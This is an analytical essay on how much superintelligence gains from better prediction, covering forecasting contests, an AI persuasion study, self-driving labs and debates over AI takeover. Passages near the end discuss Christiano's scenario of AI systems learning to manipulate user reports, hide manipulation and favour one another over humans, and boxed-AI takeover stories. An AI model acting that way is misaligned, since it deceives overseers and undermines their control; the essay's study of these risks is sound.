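An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so one miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. But superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the results. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, which consists of competition maths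 problems. The superforecasters, who worked through the forecasting company Hypermind, underestimated it most. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated.

If everyone had roughly the same public evidence, the superforecasters' larger errors reflect a lack of ability. Published research had already shown that language models improved steadily with more data and computing power. Someone who took this trend seriously would have expected higher scores.

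A sceptic can reply that these misses amount to one mistake. All the benchmarks depended on the same thing, the general pace of progress in AI, and anyone who underestimated it would have been wrong about all of them. Statisticians can put a number on this. If n errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is only 1.2. And the forecasters who did better may simply have been people who always expect rapid progress, and who would have looked foolish if it had stalled.

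The reply is good for the first year of Steinhardt's contests but weaker for the second. By then everyone had seen that progress was faster than expected, and a good reasoner should have revised her view of the general pace. The machine-learning researchers became better calibrated, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress, which looks more like a failure to use evidence than one unlucky guess.

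However, the failure may be confined to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on the 2022 tournament that included the Olympiad question. Its 169 participants made forecasts on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

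Even if superforecasters missed a clear signal about AI, other people found it. The superforecasters' mistake would be evidence that someone can forecast better than they do on an unfamiliar technical subject, but not that anyone can do much better than the best-informed humans.

Alexander thinks such questions may have unusually high ceilings. His example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He suggests that someone who understood AI and economics perfectly could know almost everything relevant to the answer. This seems too optimistic, because the answer may also depend on laws nobody has drafted yet and on what voters will accept in the 2040s.

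### Is AI already better at persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor base their predictions about persuasion and forecasting on the same argument, but researchers can test the persuasion prediction faster because they don't have to wait for elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again.

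The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
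| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations, but it did not clearly make them more persuasive. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

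The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across all the groups, persuasiveness closely tracked the number of claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

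These three experiments don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they stated it, because people give up nothing when they change their minds about a policy in a survey. The fourth comes closer, because people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7.

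But Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected a similar test in their essay, in which people could give up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. A pound is an even smaller sacrifice, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the stakes low. In a proper test, the AI would try to talk people into something that clearly hurt them, such as taking out a bad loan. Researchers can't ethically do this with large sums, so the best evidence may eventually come from records of fraud.

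The human persuaders also lacked the "simple automated tools" that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Since the AI won by delivering more facts, a persuader who could paste in prepared evidence might have closed part of the gap.

The experiments weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that human speed is irrelevant in most areas and that people are already near the limit of persuasion. In text conversations, speed mattered a great deal, and the AI was much more persuasive than world-class debaters. But among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

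AI forecasters get part of their advantage in a similar way, by reading far more than a person has time for. But the extra reading improves a forecast only if it contains information about the outcome, whereas even false claims worked in these conversations.

### How to recognise a plateau

Alexander expected one year of results to show which way forecasting was going, and two years to settle the question. That timetable is plausible if AI forecasters stop at the human level. He estimated that in July 2026 the best AI systems scored about 31 on the Metaculus scale and the professionals about 36, and that simple AI forecasters were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the best systems should pass the professionals around the end of 2026. If the two were still level a year later, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

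But the same trend would not reach Alexander's lowest anchor, 56, until late 2028. Two years of steady gains would therefore be consistent with a limit of either 56 or 85, and progress could still stop soon afterward.

The human benchmark will also change. Professional forecasters increasingly use AI, and traders who use it push prices towards its forecasts. If every trader had the same excellent system, it could never beat the market, because the price would already contain its forecast. A shrinking advantage over the market could therefore mean that forecasts are improving. To avoid this problem, researchers could keep an old AI system unchanged and give it and the latest systems the same new questions and search tools, without access to prices. If the latest systems stopped increasing their lead over the old one, progress would have stalled.

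Even a real plateau could be caused by something other than missing information, such as too few past questions to train on. Researchers could check by giving the best systems a fixed set of documents and varying the model and the time it has to think. If neither change made a difference but new documents improved the forecasts, the systems would probably have extracted nearly everything they could from the original set. If new documents didn't help either, the systems might be bad at using evidence.

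Such tests need many questions whose outcomes are in real doubt. To have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage implied by the 54% anchor, researchers would need about 360 independent questions with a market probability of 50%. For the 62% anchor, they would need about 100. The spring 2026 contest between Metaculus's bots and professionals had only 99 shared questions, and many were not close. ForecastBench has far more, but Good Judgment pointed out in April 2026 that the ones with known answers were mostly short-range or drawn from databases. Neither contest could yet have shown whether AI is much better than people at forecasting a close election a year away.

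## Can a more intelligent system obtain the information it lacks?

Forecasting contests fix the evidence in advance, or at least limit it to what people have already written down. Outside a contest, someone who lacks a fact can often go and get it. titotal, the computational physicist who examined the falling-apple claim, imagines an AI that has chatted with an employee for a week and must guess his password on the first try. If the password is the name of his first cat, the chat log contains almost nothing about it, and more thought won't change that. But an AI still in the conversation could ask him about his childhood pets. Information limits the guess only while the AI has nothing but the log, and choosing what to ask takes capability.

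### What an answer is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which someone expects to do better by deciding after seeing it instead of before:

value of a test = expected payoff of the best choice made after the result − expected payoff of the best choice made now

Suppose a company has a compound with a 30% chance of working as a drug. Developing it would earn £100 million if it works and lose £60 million if it doesn't. The expected result is a loss of £12 million, so without further evidence the company should drop it and earn nothing. A test that was always right would let the company develop the compound only in the 30% of cases where it works, so the test would be worth £30 million. A test that was right 80% of the time would be worth £15.6 million.

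A test that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing to the company. A positive result would raise the chance of success only from 30% to 34%, and the company needs 37.5% to break even, so it would drop the compound whatever the result. The test would still slightly improve a forecaster's Brier score.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a similar rule for automated laboratories. The laboratory scores each possible experiment by its expected payoff, plus a bonus for the information it should provide about how the world works, minus penalties for cost and risk, and runs the one with the highest score next. The bonus makes sense because a result that changes nothing today may affect a later decision.

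Choosing questions well means fewer are needed to learn the same fact. Finding one item among 1,024 takes 10 yes-or-no questions if each one splits the remaining items in half, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Checking the items one by one takes about 512 questions on average. Halving is faster because each answer is expected to reveal more. Asking whether the item is in the first half provides one bit of information, while asking whether it is item 1 provides an average of about 0.011 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no.

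If all the items are equally likely, even a superintelligence could not guarantee success with nine questions. It could do better on average only if it had reason to think some items were more likely than others. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, any system would need at least about 19 questions to find the item reliably.

Obtaining missing information also depends on which tests are possible. If exactly one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus, a laboratory can mix drops from half of them and test the mixture to rule out half the samples at once. A lock with 1,024 combinations can only be tried one combination at a time, so a burglar who knows nothing else about it needs about 512 tries on average, however intelligent he is. A good safecracker instead listens to the mechanism, which is a different kind of test.

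A system can also save time without asking fewer questions. If each blood test takes a day, repeatedly halving the samples takes ten days. But the laboratory can number the samples in binary and prepare ten mixtures at once, one for each digit. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, and so on. After one day, the ten results give the number of the infected sample. This works because no test depends on the result of another, but in research they often do.

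### Experiments take calendar time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem will solve it. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he responded to a scenario in which a new superintelligence takes a few hours to work out how artificial proteins fold, orders some by email and has working nanotechnology within days.

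Kelly replied that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading the existing papers, because they do not contain enough data. Finding out requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. A fast computer simulation would not avoid the wait, since scientists would have to check it against real cells. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepted that AI would speed up science and raise questions that no human would.

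Kelly's argument is a good one against discoveries arriving overnight, but it is less convincing about years or decades. When experiments have to build on one another, the length of a research project is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the time each round takes. Kelly gives good reasons to think that a round has a minimum length, but he does not show that scientists already use close to the fewest rounds possible.

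Protein folding, part of the scenario he rejected, supports both sides. AlphaFold now spares biologists many experiments, but it could learn to do so only from the results of decades of earlier experiments.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the extremes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Borrowing an idea from economics, he argues that a project may gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He calls the benefit of being smarter at a given task the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists five factors that can keep it low.

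| Limiting factor | Example | How intelligence might loosen the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on animals take months | Develop tests on cells that replace some of them |
| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between their theories | Get a bigger accelerator built sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another | Very little for chaos, but better tools can isolate causes in biology |
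| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or make some trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects these factors to hold back even a very capable AI at first. He thinks it will find ways around many of them over time, but never around physical laws. One way around a slow experiment is to stop it early. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) describes a method that uses measurements taken partway through an experiment to decide what to do next, so a laboratory doesn't have to finish every sample before learning from it.

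He also answers biologists who say that AI can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. The AI he has in mind would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, directing robots or people to run them, and inventing new ways to measure things. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His reasons are that the same few people often make several of them, that many came from small projects, and that some could have been made years earlier.

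Amodei's example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. He writes that biologists had known it as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to realize it could be used for gene editing. In fact, Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeated stretches of DNA in 1987 without knowing what they were for. It was not until 2005 that others reported that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, a comparison that required sequences from those viruses. Experiments confirmed the link with immunity in 2007, and in 2012 researchers showed how to redirect the system to cut a chosen piece of DNA. A more intelligent biologist might have gotten there considerably sooner, but for much of the 25 years biologists also lacked the evidence.

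### Could calculation replace the experiment?

Computational materials science, titotal's own field, shows why even a powerful computer would struggle to replace laboratory experiments, although the laws of physics that govern ordinary materials are known. One of the most useful properties of a semiconductor is its band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It affects the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. In principle, anyone can calculate it by solving the Schrödinger equation for all the electrons in the material.

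The trouble is that every electron interacts with every other, so one cannot treat them separately. If a program divides space into K points along each of three directions, a direct description of N electrons takes

K^(3N) numbers

The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons. Describing them on a grid with only 10 points in each direction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store that many numbers, so the problem can't be solved this way.

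Physicists therefore use approximations. A fast one called LDA treats each electron roughly as if the others were spread evenly around it, and it often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. A slower one called GW is much better, but in the tests that titotal cites, its errors were still about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. By titotal's rough estimate, if a supercomputer takes one minute to run LDA for 100 electrons, it takes 100 minutes to run GW. For 10,000 electrons, LDA would take two years and GW 19,000 years. No known method can guarantee a band gap within 1% for every material.

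Approximate calculations still save much laboratory work. Researchers can run a quick simulation of thousands of candidate materials, discard 90% of them, run a slower, more accurate simulation on the rest, and then make and test the few that remain. The simulations only have to be good enough to rank the candidates, because the experiments correct their errors.

A superintelligence might find much better approximations. The figure of 10⁸⁴ comes from the crudest way of writing down the problem, and real materials have regularities that a clever method can exploit. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that the hardest problems of this type are probably beyond even quantum computers, but we can infer little about ordinary crystals from their proof. titotal accepts that machine learning or quantum computing might help and argues only that nobody can assume they will.

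Even an exact solution would describe only an ideal crystal. A real block of silicon contains impurities and defects that affect its band gap, and someone has to measure them. Its properties are therefore hard to predict because both the calculation is enormous and the evidence is incomplete.

### How many experiments can good choices save?

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the algorithm uses each result to choose the next one. The usual method is Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, estimates how uncertain the model is about untried recipes, and picks the recipe with the best prospect of improving on the current best.

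*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how much such methods reduce the number of experiments needed to reach a goal. The measure is the number a reference method needs divided by the number the algorithm needs. Across 33 comparisons, this ratio ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, which would mean 10 experiments instead of 60.

However, the reference method was usually a random choice of recipes, and few chemists work that way. Only seven of the 33 comparisons ran new physical experiments, while the others replayed old data or used simulations. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only 40% measured performance against a reference, and teams with disappointing algorithms may have been less inclined to do so.

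Human experts are much harder for an algorithm to beat than random choice is. To find the best temperature for making a material, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and an algorithm needed 10. In another comparison, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm tried to improve the yield of a reaction by adjusting its conditions. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because the algorithm started with no knowledge of chemistry. By the 15th experiment the algorithm had overtaken them, and within 50 it found the best conditions available, which none of the chemists did.

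Choosing experiments well also helps less when a system can run many of them, because even random choices eventually cover most of the possibilities. It therefore helps most when each experiment is slow or expensive, as in Kelly's examples.

Bayesian optimisation is a fairly simple statistical procedure, so a more capable system might choose better still. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water to match a target's absorption of light at three wavelengths. The prompt called the ingredients and measurements only x and y, so that Claude could not use its knowledge of colours. Each method had 48 attempts per target.

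| Target | Mixtures needed by Bayesian optimisation | Mixtures needed by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

Part of the gap comes from how the methods started. Qin and colleagues had the Bayesian method begin with 12 random mixtures, while Claude matched two of the targets with fewer than 12 mixtures in total. Claude began with equal amounts of every liquid and then tried each one alone. A better opening might have helped the Bayesian method a lot. Qin and colleagues also ran each method only once per target, so luck could explain some of the difference.

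Claude took an average of 19 seconds to choose each mixture, and the robot took about four and a half minutes to make and measure it. Instant thinking would have shortened each campaign by less than 7%. Matching the first target with 10 mixtures instead of 21 cut the time needed by about half. Once an AI thinks this quickly, further intelligence speeds up such work mainly by reducing the number of experiments needed.

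Faster thinking helps more where people are the slow part of the process. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a project on catalysts in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, compared with about one hour for an AI agent. The laboratory, however, ran experiments only twice as fast.

Language models do not always choose their measurements well. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements, which they could use to test new candidates or repeat earlier tests. On an artificial problem, every model ended up with a worse candidate than a simple scripted rule did. Some repeated too many tests and others too few. On data from two real proteins, the best scripted rule used at most 1% of its measurements for repeats, and every language model used more. These are failures of capability, since the models could have obtained better information from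 the same number of measurements.

A much larger project shows how much stays slow even with good automation. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell extracts, without living cells. Over six rounds the system tested 29,527 recipes and brought the cost down from $698 to $422 per gram, a reduction of 40%. (OpenAI's own summary gives more than 36,000 recipes.)

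The laboratory did not run a rival method for comparison, so we can't tell how many experiments GPT-5 saved. People also improved the cell extract and the DNA during the work. The biggest jump in performance followed those improvements, and came just after Smith and colleagues had given GPT-5 internet access and a paper describing the previous record. But GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients that were important in that paper before seeing it.

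The work took six months, though a batch normally had to incubate for only 20 hours. Six rounds of incubation would take five days if every batch in a round ran at once. Most of the six months must therefore have gone to other tasks and delays, such as preparing materials, waiting for machines and fixing problems. More robots and better planning could shorten these a great deal, which is the kind of workaround Amodei expects. Some of the enzymes GPT-5 specified were not on sale.

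Laboratories that mix liquids also get fast answers and can throw away their mistakes. *SlowLab* (2026) is a benchmark for the harder case, in which an AI agent has a year to run slow experiments in only four compartments and cannot undo them. A bad choice early in the year wastes time that the agent cannot recover, however intelligent it is.

### Four kinds of missing information

How much intelligence helps depends on why the information is missing. Some missing information is public, but nobody has read it or put it together. Some is private. Some can come only from an experiment, and some does not exist yet because it depends on future choices or chance.

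Intelligence helps most with information that is public but unread. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold closes the blood vessels in the fingers. No paper connected fish oil with Raynaud's, so he proposed it as a treatment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the case to argue that the literature contains hypotheses nobody sees, because no human can read all of it. A machine can read much more of it, and AI forecasters already benefit from searching widely. But Swanson's hypothesis still had to be tested in a trial. In 1989 a study of 32 patients found that fish oil delayed attacks in people with the ordinary form of Raynaud's, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

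Private information includes a company's unpublished sales, a general's plans and the many things that only people on the spot know. A capable system can infer some of it from traces such as prices, job advertisements or satellite pictures. It can also ask for it or buy it, and persuasive skill and knowing whom to ask may help. But the owner of a secret can refuse, lie or plant false traces. King points out that science is easier for AI than business, politics or war because nature does not try to deceive anyone. A rival with a capable AI of its own would also be better at hiding things, so a system's intelligence relative to its rivals matters more here than its absolute level.

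When only experiments can answer a question, a better reasoner can get by with fewer, run more of them at the same time and sometimes invent a faster measurement. King's robot scientist, Adam, worked out the functions of yeast genes by choosing the experiments that would best separate its competing hypotheses. In 2004 King and his colleagues reported that this cost about a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random, and about a third as much as always running the cheapest one. But Adam still had to wait for the yeast to grow. Finding out whether a drug prevents a disease over ten years takes ten years, unless somebody discovers an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. Confirming that the sign is reliable may also take ten years, although researchers can sometimes check it at once using old blood samples from people whose later health is known.

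Intelligence helps least when the information does not exist yet. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) quotes a thought experiment by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Hitler, Stalin and Mao could each have been conceived female, and the twentieth century would then have gone very differently. Someone who knew everything about European and Chinese politics in 1870 could not have known how those three conceptions would turn out. Sotala accepts that such limits are real, but adds that their existence does not show that human forecasters are close to reaching them.

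Future choices are often easier to predict than future accidents, because people form intentions before they act and will sometimes reveal them, as in the Dutch survey about having children. An AI could ask a minister's advisers which way she is leaning, but if she has not decided, they can only give it a probability. The AI may then do best to keep its options open until she decides. Waiting is also the only way to test a new long-range forecasting method on events that nobody knows about yet. The first results for ten-year forecasts arrive after ten years, however quickly the system learns from them.

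## Does an AI need to predict far ahead in order to prevail?

Even an AI that asked every useful question and ran every useful experiment would face events that nobody can foresee. Some writers conclude that superintelligence would bring little strategic advantage. The conference paper *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) makes this argument, treating intelligence as the ability to predict the future and choose actions that serve one's goals. It concludes that a machine with vastly more computing power might be only marginally more intelligent than a person, because greater precision extends forecasts of chaotic systems only slightly.

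The paper supports this with a test in which the chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 half-played games. Once the program was searching about half a million positions per move, doubling the search changed its choice only about 5% of the time. Even so, the paper estimates that a player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games. At 60%, the odds of winning are 3 to 2. If every doubling brought the same advantage, and the odds multiplied as chess ratings assume, ten doublings would give odds of about 58 to 1, or a 98% chance of winning. The true figure is probably lower, because the gains seem to shrink as the searches get longer.

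### What a small edge is worth

Suppose a bettor picks the right side of an even-odds bet 54% of the time, while everyone else is right half the time. If everything depends on one bet, her chance of winning is only four percentage points higher than anyone else's, and she is almost as likely to lose as to win.

If she can bet repeatedly, her money grows fastest in the long run when she stakes 8% of it each time, which is her chance of winning minus her chance of losing. The logarithm of her wealth then grows by an average of

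0.54 × ln(1.08) + 0.46 × ln(0.92) ≈ 0.0032 per bet

Over 1,000 independent bets this adds up to 3.2. Since e^3.2 is about 25, she would typically finish with about 25 times her original money, before fees and limits on the size of her bets. She would also have about one chance in nine of finishing with less than she started with. (Alexander's lowest anchor for AI forecasters, which also happens to be 54%, describes a larger edge. A system at that level would win about 64% of its bets against an undecided market.)

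The 25-fold gain is fragile. Other people may stop taking her bets, and an 8% fee on each stake would wipe out her expected profit. Her mistakes may also be correlated. The formula for correlated errors in forecasts of AI progress implies that 1,000 bets with a correlation of 0.1 between them average out luck only about as well as ten independent bets.

An AI with slightly better judgement than people should therefore gain most where it can make many separate attempts, as in trading, advertising or the search for flaws in software. A war or a coup offers very few such attempts. But the money an AI makes from many small bets could buy it a much stronger position in a decisive conflict, even if it is hardly better than people at any single decision.

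### People with AI tools against an AI with plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue more carefully for a small advantage. They accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields and that someone may build a system that makes plans lasting years. But they doubt that such a system could overpower humanity through "three-dimensional chess", their term for strategies too deep for people to follow.

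Barak and Edelman distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal leads to something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a won game of chess. A long-term goal requires a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out, such as making a country richer over a generation. Their argument then runs as follows:

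1. The further ahead a decision reaches, the less extra information processing improves it.
2. Leading a company or a country, or taking over the world, depends on decisions that reach far ahead.
3. People will have powerful AI systems to do their short-term work.
4. An AI with long-term plans will therefore have no overwhelming advantage over people who use such systems.

They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They expect the AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but the AI chief executive to be only slightly better than the human one, if at all.

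Barak and Edelman support their claim about horizons mainly with examples from weather and economic forecasting, where complicated models do no better than simple ones once the forecast reaches far enough ahead. In the LessWrong discussion of their essay, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment, objected that weather settles into a stable pattern of averages, while wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time. She argued that a planner can aim at these slow trends and work backwards to what it should do today.

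Barak replied that the predictable part of the distant future is simple, so a simple rule captures it, and that complicated strategies are more sensitive to noise. This is a good answer if the AI's advantage has to come from a better forecast of the trend. But a long-term plan can be simple too. Anyone can predict that money, computing power and allies will be useful in ten years, and the difficult part is getting them. An AI that was much better at getting them would not need a better forecast.

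### Do leaders need to be clever?

Barak and Edelman supported their claim about leadership with figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
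| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, boards and voters would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers.

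The table also contains evidence against them, because the chief executives of larger companies scored higher. A commenter pointed to another study of the Swedish data, which found that executives' scores rose steadily with company size and pay, though the effect was modest.

Average intelligence scores can also be unremarkable even if more intelligence always helps. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that this could happen if chief executives also need something else, such as charisma, and candidates rarely have both. Even without such a trade-off, choosing people for several qualities lowers the average of each. Suppose the heads of large companies are the top one in a thousand in overall suitability, which has a correlation of 0.25 with intelligence. If both are normally distributed, the executives will average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability,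 but only 0.25 × 3.4, or 0.85, in intelligence. This matches the table, although the model assumes that each extra point of intelligence adds as much to suitability as the last.

The same model supports Barak and Edelman in one way, since a correlation of 0.25 means that other qualities matter a good deal more among people. An AI might have those qualities too. It might also be so far outside the human range that we could learn little about it by comparing Swedish mayors with doctors. Barak acknowledged that a sudden benefit might appear at some enormous level of intelligence, but he saw no evidence for one. He thought human achievements have long depended more on how many people work together, and with what tools, than on how clever each person is.

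Edelman, commenting as benedelman, conceded that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article", because good evidence on intelligence and long-term strategy is hard to find. He added that even if cleverer executives did better, short-term AI tools might provide the same benefit.

### Can people rely on their AI tools?

Barak and Edelman expect most useful AI to have short-term goals, partly because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for success. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system that needs 100 actions will succeed only about 0.6% of the time, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. Shorter tasks give it much more feedback. When Barak and Edelman wrote this, reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games. Developers have since used it widely on language models, which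 makes the obstacle look less severe, but a system still gets rewards more often when long tasks are broken into short ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with much of the essay, including its doubts that an AI would outwit humanity through elaborate strategy. His main objection was that the short-term tools might not keep serving people's interests. If a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it according to what users report in the first hour after release, the AI may learn to manipulate the reports. If the company penalises every manipulation it discovers, the AI may learn to manipulate only in ways the company does not discover. None of this requires superhuman long-range planning. If the same thing happened throughout the economy, people would be relying on AI systems that had reason to help one another rather than humans.

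Edelman answered that such behaviour would hurt the companies themselves, as dishonest accounting does, and that they would notice at least some of it in time. He also argued that AI systems would have to deceive people very consistently for the essay's conclusion to fail. Barak added that companies could divide the work between separate AIs, training one to write code and another to find its faults. Christiano compared this to people with no knowledge of software supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. He thought it might work if the skill gap were small, but was less hopeful if it were large.

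This disagreement is about the motives of AI systems and how well people can supervise them. Barak and Edelman could be right about the limits of long-range prediction and still be wrong about the outcome, because Christiano's scenario doesn't require anyone to predict years ahead.

One of their own footnotes also gives a reason for caution. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Chess is a short-term task by their definition, so they can consistently expect human leaders to remain useful for longer. But the example shows that a partnership that is strong at one level of AI can become pointless at the next. AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI tools are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence.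 In its view, the argument about horizons shows that the difference in skill may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger's pinball player could not predict more than about 12 bounces, however intelligent she was. Readers of his essay objected that good players do not try to. They catch the ball on a flipper, shoot it up a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. Heninger had described this strategy himself and remarked that it makes for a boring game, but the objectors replied that someone who wants a high score will not mind being bored.

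In Heninger's simplified machine, an error grows about fivefold with each bounce. Suppose the player can touch the ball during the game and return it to within 0.1 millimetres of its intended path. The error is then 0.5 millimetres after one bounce, 2.5 after two and 12.5 after three, which is still less than the 20-millimetre radius of a disk. A nudge every three bounces would therefore keep the ball in play indefinitely. The forecast horizon would determine how often she has to correct the ball's path, rather than how long she can play.

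Steering still takes information. To offset a fivefold growth in error, the player needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of new information about the ball at each bounce. Over 1,000 bounces that comes to about 2,300 bits, less than a tiny photograph contains. Predicting the same 1,000 bounces from the launch would take the same number of bits, but she would need them all at the start, as a position accurate to about 700 decimal places, which no physical measurement could provide. If she corrects the ball as she goes, she can collect the information a little at a time, from errors large enough to see.

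Engineers routinely control systems by making frequent corrections instead of predicting far ahead. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is turbulent and would escape almost at once if left alone, so fast control systems keep adjusting the magnetic fields that hold it in place. These systems do not have to be very intelligent, because they act before small errors have time to grow.

Sometimes an agent can remove the instability itself. A pendulum balanced upright on its pivot will normally fall, but it stays up if the pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, even if nobody measures which way it is leaning. A government that cannot predict next year's hurricanes can change its taxes and insurance rules so that fewer people build houses on exposed coasts. Someone who only wants a high pinball score could open the machine and change the display.

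An agent can also choose a plan that does not depend on what it cannot predict. A driver choosing between a reliable road and one through a chaotic city can take the reliable road without forecasting the city's traffic. Better prediction would help her only if the city road might be worth taking.

These replies defeat the general claim that an agent cannot do well in a world it cannot predict, but they don't show that an AI could control any particular system. The pinball player has to be able to touch the ball, and a fusion reactor has magnets all around it. Nobody has anything comparable for the atmosphere. People can seed some clouds, but as AI Impacts points out, controlling the weather would require adjusting the interventions daily as new errors grew.

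Human opponents are harder still to deal with because, unlike a hurricane, a rival company or an army may change its plans in response to what the AI does. An AI that often corrects its course also has to act often, which gives people more chances to notice what it is doing.

### Which takeover stories fail?

The limits on prediction rule out one kind of story about AI. AI Impacts describes a version in which people keep an AI locked in a box and only talk to it. The AI says something that makes one of them speak in a slightly different tone to the next person she meets. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with factories building deadly nanotechnology. AI Impacts calls this sort of argument ridiculous because the chain will pass through something chaotic at some point. It adds that few people's worries about AI depend on such arguments.

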